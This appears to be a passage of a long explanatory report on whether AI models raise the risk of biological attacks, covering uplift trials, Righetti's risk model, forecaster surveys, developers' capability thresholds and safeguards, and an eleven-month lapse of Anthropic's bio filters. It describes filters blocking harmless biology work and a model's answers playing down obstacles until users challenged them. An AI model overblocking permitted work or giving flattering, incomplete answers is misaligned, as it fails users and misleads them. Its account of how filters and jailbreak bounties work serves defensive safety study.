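Those who worry more about trained people argue that this group will benefit from AI first. A biologist knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps, whereas a novice needs help with nearly all of them. The trials of written work partly support this argument, because novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone. Some trained people also have access to laboratories and materials. On this view, a trial that finds no benefit for novices is a poor safety test, because experts could have been getting dangerous help for years by the time novices succeed.

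The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200,000 people with doctorates in biology and 300 million without, and that one person in a million in each group wants to kill on a huge scale. The country would then have 300 would-be attackers without a doctorate and, on average, 0.2 with one. The two groups would produce the same number of successful attacks only if an expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice, for instance if experts succeeded in 15 percent of attempts and novices in one in 10,000. If an AI model then raised the novices' success rate to one in 1,000, they would carry out, on average, ten times as many successful attacks as the experts.

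The illustration assumes that the wish to kill is equally common in both groups, which nobody has established. It also sorts everyone into two groups, but many people have some training, though not enough to work alone. At the yearly rate SecureBio cited, a decade of American biology graduates would outnumber the people with doctorates in the example by more than six to one, and these graduates know enough to use a model well. In his 2026 essay, Amodei was concerned with a similar group, people with a science or engineering degree in another field.

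Novices may gain from AI before experts do if the experts are attempting something harder. In 2025, Anthropic put safeguards on its models to keep novices from making known weapons, but judged that those models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer give that assurance about its newest models. On any one task, a trained person will probably benefit sooner than a novice. But an expert who already knows how to do the task gains little from help with it, and needs a stronger model to go beyond existing knowledge.

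Novices and partly trained people matter more than experts for judging the 2023 forecast, because only they could add *many* more actors. Help to experts also counts when judging the total danger, because one capable scientist with a better weapon could do more harm than a hundred beginners who fail.

### What the records miss

A developer can monitor only its own services. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user moved some of the work to another company's model, which Anthropic could not monitor. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. Misuse reports therefore give a minimum number of cases, and they cover people who use well-monitored services better than people who deliberately avoid them.

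Any count of the people using an AI service to plan an attack is uncertain, because harmful work resembles harmless work. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them intend harm. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged users would intend harm. Investigators can narrow the list by looking at who the users are and what else they do, but the number of suspicious accounts will never be a good estimate of the number of attackers.

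The absence of any publicly known AI-assisted biological attack is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thought in 2023 that AI was equally likely to raise the annual chance of a major attack to 5 percent or leave it at 1 percent. Three years would pass without an attack about 86 percent of the time in the first case and 97 percent in the second. After three years without an attack, that person should still put the probability of the higher risk at about 47 percent, down from 50. The evidence about current models is even weaker, because the models available for most of that time were much less capable, and someone who began planning with a 2026 model might not have finished.

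## Turning measured help into a yearly probability of an attack

A trial can show that ten more people in every hundred finish a laboratory task when they have AI. To estimate how much more likely an epidemic has become, we also need to know how many people resemble the participants, how many of them want to cause an epidemic, how many would give up or get caught, and whether the disease would spread.

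*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to fill in these steps. The research organisation GovAI published it before the results of the Active Site trial, which Righetti helped to lead, came out. The paper covers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus to cause an epidemic. State programmes, larger groups and other biological weapons would need separate calculations. A commentary in TIME criticised AI safety work for concentrating too heavily on this scenario.

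### The six inputs

Righetti multiplies six estimates. The first is the number of people in the world with the relevant education and enough money to try. He scales up American data to get about 150,000 people with laboratory-based biology PhDs, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.

The second is the share of each group who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and the police left them alone. He settled on 20 percent of the PhDs, 1 percent of the science graduates and 0.05 percent of the others. Some of the experts he interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed using online resources.

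This share depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti used past plots, research on how terrorists prepare and a survey of forecasters to estimate how quickly would-be attackers give up. Of those who put in a month of work, he thinks about 32 percent would last three months, 16 percent six months and 8 percent a year. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The survey answers implied that, without AI, 63 percent of the science graduates' successes would come from people who worked for at least a year. To make many more attackers capable, an AI model would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them quit.

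The third input is the share of capable people who would also overcome the obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as suppliers' checks and the police. The figures are about 67 percent for PhDs and 26 percent for everyone else. Righetti's summary tables label them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but his main text makes clear that they are success rates. He raised the estimate for novices because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually able or determined. The size of the increase is unclear because his text gives 50 percent, the detailed table 26 percent and the opening summary 33 percent.

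The fourth is the share of capable people who would try in a given year, where Righetti counts trying as putting in at least a month of work. He estimates 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.01 per million for others. For science graduates, he got about 0.01 per million from historical cases he judged comparable and about 0.1 from plots to assassinate American presidents, and some survey answers went as high as 100. Public records may also miss most attempts. For one toxin, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

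The fifth input is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti multiplied three rough judgements of 40, 50 and 80 percent to get 16 percent, which he rounded to 20. He relied heavily on private conversations and withheld some of his reasoning because it was sensitive, so readers can't fully check the estimate.

The last input is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million. Data on natural epidemics is plentiful, but the average depends on a few enormous ones. Most of the sources he compared gave averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. These averages fell to 0.4 million to 1.1 million when he left out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people.

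Righetti rated the evidence strong for the number of people and the number of deaths, and moderate for the practical obstacles. He rated it weak for laboratory success, the number who would try, and the chance of an epidemic, so half of the inputs depend mainly on judgement.

### Working through the published example

In Righetti's main example, future AI models pass two tests. The first is a trial in which AI enables a further 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that experts score at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. The 2023 teams that had only the internet averaged about 3.5 on that scale. Models from mid-2025 showed no sign of passing the first test, since Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit even on the easier tasks of the Active Site trial.

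Righetti also assumed that an AI model this capable would help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. He left the figures for practical obstacles unchanged because he judged that two effects would roughly cancel out. AI would help with planning, but people who could succeed only with AI would be less able on average than those who could succeed without it. Arrows show what changes in the example.

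| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

Without AI, the number of capable science graduates is 20 million × 1% × 26%, or 52,000. At 0.03 per million, the chance that one of them attacks in a given year is about 0.16 percent. With AI, the number rises to 20 million × 11% × 26%, or 572,000, and at 0.06 per million the yearly chance of an attack is about 3.4 percent. Repeating this for the other groups and adding the results gives the total chance of an attack. Multiplying that by 20 percent gives the chance of an epidemic, and multiplying again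 by 2.5 million gives the *expected deaths* per year, which averages the deaths from a rare disaster over all years, including those without one.

| Result | Without AI, by hand | Without AI, published (90% range) | With AI, by hand | With AI, published (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 98,000 | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 1.13 million | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.1% | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
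| Expected deaths a year | 3,900 | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 28,000 | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

The hand calculation doesn't match the published totals exactly because Righetti ran a simulation that picked a random value for each input from its plausible range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The totals he published appear to be the middle results, which can differ a good deal from the product of the central values. The hand calculation still confirms that the row about obstacles contains success rates. Reading that row as the share of people stopped would give about 230,000 capable people without AI, far above the published 89,000.

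A middle result can also fail to reflect how bad the worst cases are. If three equally likely runs gave 100, 2,000 and 30,000 deaths a year, the middle result would be 2,000 but the average would be 10,700. The average matters more to someone who wants to reduce deaths over the long run, so the published death figures may be too low for that purpose even if every input is right.

The calculations with and without AI share many uncertain inputs, so if attempts are rarer than Righetti thinks, both results fall. The overlap between the published ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. We can be more confident that such an AI model would multiply the risk several times than that the risk would end up near 1 percent.

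### Why the risk rises less than the number of capable people

In the example, the number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. In the hand calculation, PhDs fall from a fifth of the capable people without AI to less than 4 percent with it, and their share of the expected attacks falls from about three-quarters to about a fifth.

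Even the sevenfold rise depends on Righetti's assumption that science graduates and others would become twice as likely to try. Without it, the hand calculation gives a 4.4-fold rise, to about 0.7 percent a year. A laboratory trial can't test this assumption, because it is about how AI affects people's motives.

Two other assumptions affect how far a trial result applies to the real world. Almost half of the newly capable people in the hand calculation come from the group without science degrees, although the imagined trial tests only science graduates. Righetti also adds the trial's full 10 percentage points to the graduates' success rate, but he estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who start work would last the three months that participants get. If only that third benefited, the graduates' success rate would rise to about 4 percent instead of 11, and the yearly chance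 of an epidemic would be about 0.7 percent, even with the assumed rise in attempts. The correction might be smaller, since some people would finish early and others would continue past three months.

Trials could also understate how much AI helps. Righetti later pointed out in his post for METR that other people may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial would miss the effect of those tools.

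The greatest uncertainty in the estimate without AI is how often trained biologists would attempt an attack. Righetti's range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million a year. If we change only that input in the hand calculation, the yearly chance of an epidemic ranges from 0.05 to 1.2 percent, a wider gap than between his estimates with and without AI. More laboratory trials would not narrow the range of attempt rates, but Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be better placed to do so.

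The inputs also amplify one another. In his simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when he raised only their rate of trying to 1 per million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000. A study that measures ability and treats motives as fixed could therefore seriously underestimate the danger if attacks become both easier and more tempting.

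Righetti tried a more extreme scenario in which AI helps discover new viruses as well. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only a little further, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rose to 52,000 because he assumed the epidemics would be deadlier.

### What the reviewers thought

In the spring of 2025, Righetti paid 11 people to review his work and make their own estimates. Six were specialists, including Casagrande, who had led the 2023 tests for Anthropic, and Kathleen Vogel, a professor who has written on whether such threats are exaggerated. The other five were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

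Their middle estimate was that, in the main example, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists alone expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a smaller increase than Righetti expected. Individual reviewers disagreed far more than these figures suggest, and on some inputs their ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew over the course of the calculation, with the typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

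The similar middle estimates only modestly support Righetti's numbers, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning and may have stayed close to it. One reviewer commented that they did not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. Some considered raising the estimated number of people who would try but decided that this was too speculative. Another worried that the method compounded errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

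### A larger survey and the estimated effect of safeguards

Righetti's reviewers saw his estimates before giving their own, but the participants in an earlier and larger survey did not. For that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the risk in 2028. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (July 2025) reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* that the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent.

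The experts then considered 13 things that AI models might be able to do by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent, five times the baseline estimate, if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

The survey's 0.3 percent is close to Righetti's 0.15 percent, but the survey covered accidents as well as attacks, whoever caused them, and set a death threshold ten times as high. Righetti also co-wrote the survey and used its answers to estimate several of his inputs, although he says he did not know its median for overall risk when he made his own estimate. The agreement between the two figures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were fully separate.

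Experts in the survey also estimated how much safeguards would help. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25 percent. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory checks on DNA orders and customers, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. The starting estimate was 0.3 percent, so the two measures together removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

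The estimate of 0.4 percent is an opinion about what strict safeguards might achieve, not a measurement, and it depends on a demanding condition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the safeguards included a rule that frontier models must be proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove their protections. That condition does not hold today, because the best open-weight models score about as well on virology questions as leading closed ones. Current protection may therefore be much weaker.

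### When the predicted abilities arrived

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a story carried by Wish Pittsburgh. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also gained a second ability on the list, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

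Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that they should now put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent. But the institute surveyed another group of 77 people after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test, and their median was again 0.3 percent. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the second group was made up of different experts and forecasters and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Even so, the test result clearly did not lead the second group to put the risk at 1.5 percent.

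A likely explanation is that the first group found it hard to imagine AI passing the test so soon. When asked to suppose that it had, they may have pictured AI that was far more advanced in every way, and raised their estimates of risk to match. AI then passed the test without those other advances. All such "what if" forecasts can overstate how much one test result matters when respondents associate it with many other changes.

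### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a study of whether experts can predict how much AI helps beginners. The institute asked those 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the share of participants in the Active Site trial who would complete all three core tasks.

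| Median prediction | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Most respondents overestimated both how well beginners would do on their own and how much AI would help them. The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. After years of doing this work, the virologists may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one trial is too little evidence to rank them.

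Three months later, the institute told the respondents the results and showed them one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median started lower, at 0.18 percent, and fell to 0.10 percent.

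The revisions were small given how wrong most of the predictions had been, but they were reasonable. The trial tested models from mid-2025, while the forecast was about 2028, and beginners using AI are only one possible cause of an outbreak.

The respondents also estimated the risk given possible results of a future trial. If 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of people without it (a fivefold uplift), the median estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 percent.

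The respondents seem to have attributed most of the original 0.3 percent risk to trained people, accidents and other causes that would not grow with beginners' skills. This inference assumes that part of the risk rises in proportion to beginners' success and the rest doesn't change. For a fivefold uplift to raise the total from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, the part that changes must have been about a third of the original risk. The answer for a trial in which half succeed, ten times the 5 percent in the control group, implies almost the same share.

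Righetti's calculation gives a similar answer. If everyone without a biology PhD became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 1.9 times as high, according to the hand calculation. His main example gives a much larger rise because he assumes that beginners' success rates become at least 11 times as high, that the PhDs' success rate doubles and that more people want to try.

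The respondents expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7 percent of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6 and 7.5 percent, but the respondents had just seen the same result and one another's answers, so they could agree closely and still be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, which suggests that 7 percent may be too low.

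### Opposite mistakes about tests and laboratories

Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI models would improve on tests and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in a laboratory. The first mistake goes back at least to 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared their predictions with what had happened by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by then, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists 24.6 percent.

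Superforecasters therefore predicted AI test scores less accurately than the other group, but apparently predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results, since test scores rose quickly while AI made no clear difference in the laboratory. Their record in one area is thus a poor guide to whether we should trust them in the other.

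These mistakes affect different parts of a risk estimate. Correcting for the first is a reason to expect AI models' knowledge to grow faster than most forecasters predict, but not to assume that users will gain skill at the same rate. Many test results support the first mistake, but the only evidence for the second is one trial of mid-2025 models, which was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

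In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on near-term questions that have since been resolved also had almost no relationship with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. We therefore can't settle disagreements about biological risk by siding with whoever has predicted recent events best. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to report medians, but the median did not clearly beat a simple projection of current trends.

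### Whether such estimates are worth making

Critics object that no one can learn to estimate such rare events well, because forecasters almost never find out whether they were right. If we started out thinking that a yearly risk of 0.15 percent and one of 1.05 percent were equally likely, we would need about 77 years without an epidemic to consider the lower figure twice as likely. By then, AI models and the world would be very different.

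Experts also disagree too widely for their average to be very informative. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, reports that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent, while specialists in biological risk put it at 1 percent. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions even with similar models.

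A long chain of estimates can also give too low an answer, because people may forget at each step to assume that all the earlier ones succeeded. Righetti warned his reviewers about this mistake. An error in one input also carries through to the result. Multiplying six estimates doesn't strengthen the evidence behind them, though a figure such as 1.05 percent looks far more precise than the guesses it came from. Peppin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative and its methods immature.

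The main reply is that governments and companies have to make decisions anyway, and every decision implies a judgement about the size of the risk. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 billion a year and remove all of the risk that AI adds in Righetti's main example. He values a life at about $8.75 million, based on US government guidance. Someone who accepts that value but rejects the safeguard as too expensive implies that it would save fewer than about 1,100 lives a year on average. Righetti estimates 12,000, worth about $100 billion, but near the bottom of his range the safeguard would roughly break even. People who refuse to estimate the risk still make this judgement when they decide, but they make it harder for anyone else to examine.

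Righetti accepts that some of the uncertainty may never go away, and he reasonably wants numbers to supplement expert discussion rather than replace it. His estimate that the yearly risk might reach 1 percent is too uncertain to serve as a precise limit in a law or company policy. His calculation is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. Two people who argue over whether AI is dangerous may agree about what it can do in a laboratory but disagree about how many people would try to start an epidemic. Better information about past plots might settle their argument, but another trial with beginners would not.

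## Deciding whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards

AI companies release new models every few months, and each time they have to decide how strong the model's safeguards need to be. They can't wait for researchers to agree on the yearly risk of an epidemic, so the leading developers have adopted rules based on forecasts like Amodei's. A company describes a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic calls its rule the Responsible Scaling Policy.

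The tests often give no clear answer, so the company also has to decide what to do when it is unsure.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

A small trial gives a range of plausible values for how much a model helps. The company has shown that the model is dangerous if the whole range is above the threshold, and has ruled the danger out if the whole range is below it. If the threshold falls inside the range, the trial has done neither, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

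Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, whose result in the planning trial was close to the threshold and too uncertain to show whether the model had crossed it. The company released the model with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic later called this decision precautionary, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

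Claude Sonnet 4 came out at the same time with only the baseline safeguards. Its ratio in the planning trial was well below the threshold of 2.8, but on the wider reading of the margins of error the true ratio could have been as high as 3.0, so the trial alone may not have ruled out the danger. Anthropic also had other evidence, which it described in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), its first general assessment of its models' dangers. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker and similar to an older model.

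A rule that requires stronger safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out that its model is dangerous gives the company a reason to test well. An inconclusive or badly run trial leads to safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. If the rule required safeguards only after the company had shown that the model was dangerous, the same trial would let it release the model without them. The cautious rule also makes sense because an unnecessary filter does far less damage than an epidemic.

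Developers add stronger safeguards as a precaution when they are unsure how dangerous a model is, so the decision to add them is poor evidence about the forecast. Anyone who cites it as proof that AI now enables novices to make biological weapons is claiming more than the developer did.

The rule also gives companies less reason to keep testing, because they gain little by learning whether a model needed the safeguards it already has. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards. By February 2026 it had not repeated the planning trial with Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, and still relied on the results for Opus 4. In the system card (safety report) for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the safeguards are already in place. That is reasonable for a company deciding what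 to release, but the public still has no answer to the question Amodei raised.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A model that can do this counts as "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, and by novices it means people with a basic technical background. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had used the same reasoning two months earlier.

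Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. This is a weaker finding than reaching the critical level would be, but the company prepared extra protections in response.

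The three companies' labels aren't interchangeable, because they use different baselines and tests. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that automatically scored benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. A company that relies mainly on benchmarks can say little about how dangerous its models are once they outscore the experts.

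"Cannot rule out" has since become a standard in other fields too. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one.

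CB-1 is close to Amodei's forecast because a great many people have basic technical training. CB-2 is about making a few capable groups more dangerous.

Anthropic treats all its recent leading models as having reached CB-1, but it doesn't claim to know that they have. In February 2026 it wrote that it had "significant uncertainty" about the risk because it doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it can only test models on safer stand-ins for the real tasks. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1. In September, it put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same category in that model's system card.

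Most of the argument in 2026 was therefore about CB-2. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent on a test of creative biology on which people with PhDs averaged 14 percent, and slightly above the human baseline on a test of biological data analysis. Anthropic still judged the model below CB-2, because experts who questioned it found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help would matter most to someone developing a novel weapon.

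| Model | Main reason for placing it below CB-2 | How sure Anthropic was |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Few new ideas, and serious mistakes in written protocols | Low risk, but "substantial uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Weak ideas and poor strategic judgement | Much less sure than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Weaker overall than Mythos 5, despite similar test scores | Depends on the judgement about Mythos 5 |
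| Claude Mythos 5.1 (later in 2026) | The same weaknesses, plus misread research and unrealistic plans | Confidence "modestly" reduced by a problem with the version tested |

The clearest change of tone was in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold but still restricted its help with dual-use biology research, and it did the same with Mythos 5.1.

The evidence about Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and scored its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. They described it as a reliable partner for reviewing research. But its answers played down obstacles until users challenged them, and users who didn't know how to do this tended to carry its errors forward.

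Another exercise came closer to testing what CB-2 describes. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

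Anthropic agreed with the firm that ran the exercise that non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is limited evidence that a model can replace scarce experts. There were only five teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped. A typical specialist in plant disease is also not one of the few best people in the world. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the conclusion that the model cannot substitute for expertise, and a larger exercise with a control group would be more useful than another benchmark.

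In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### The change to the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold between its February and August Risk Reports. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold, or at least that it could not rule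 this out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the new wording described the main danger reasonably well but worried that it ignored other ways a model could help. He also argued that a company should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when one of its models is about to break it. Setting a threshold in advance is useful because the company can't then reconsider it under pressure to release a product.

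In Anthropic's defence, "significantly help" is vague, and a model that saves an expert a few weeks of reading might fit that description without making a novel weapon much more likely. The company also added safeguards to Mythos 5 that the new threshold did not require. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have made good release decisions so far, and he expects them to respond to obvious danger whatever their rules say. If he is right, the public is relying more on the companies' judgement than on their thresholds.

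Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also roughly estimated the risk from novel weapons in August. For each well-resourced group or state, it estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance of an attempt to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, a 1 to 10 percent chance of the attempt succeeding, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends and would fit ten such groups. He thinks the inputs are too low, especially for large states that believe they could succeed. At the top of the range, the yearly risk would be about 0.2 percent. Surveys of forecasters give similar estimates for all human-caused epidemics, but the disaster considered here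 would be much worse.

### What the stronger safeguards do

Anthropic trains all its models to refuse dangerous requests. For models that it treats as having reached CB-1, it adds filters, separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's answers as they appear and block dangerous content. It also protects the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. Anthropic considers this security good enough to stop most thieves, but not governments or sophisticated insiders.

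Some customers need help that the filters would block, so Anthropic vets them and exempts them. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic also offers an unfiltered version on secure US government networks to people with security clearances. Each exemption helps legitimate work but adds another person Anthropic has to trust.

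Anthropic's argument doesn't require perfect filters. The company expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that gets past the filters briefly, or makes the model's answers worse, would not be enough. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for finding a general way to defeat the filters, and more than 100 people a month have taken part. By February, it knew of no such method that was public, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers found privately.

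Anthropic admits that it can't be confident that an attacker would need prolonged help. Mowshowitz thinks a single exchange could matter a great deal to someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge. His objection is strongest for trained people, because a novice who needs help at nearly every step would still have to get past the filters repeatedly.

Filters also block harmless work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it passed flagged questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the average share of affected sessions below 5 percent, including those flagged for other subjects such as computer security. It acknowledged that some flagged requests were harmless. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, for approved users.

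Two months later, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filter still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote its description of allowed and forbidden content with advice from experts and retrained the filter on new examples. Nearly everyone who asks a model about biology has a harmless purpose, so the change may not have weakened protection much. To judge that, we would need to know how many dangerous requests the old and new filters each missed.

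By November, Anthropic was releasing each top model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### Eleven months without the filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not worked for one large group of users for almost a year. Companies like Anthropic pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, which helps with training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people with this kind of access exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with Claude models while the filters were off, or about 2,700 per person.

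The Next Web reported that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and recording of flagged messages, so nobody received an alert. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms' checks could not have stopped even the kind of attacker CB-1 describes.

To find out whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

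- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model with dangerous questions.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62 unexplained conversations and a random 30 of the 378 from the exercises. They found a handful that might have been dual-use, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

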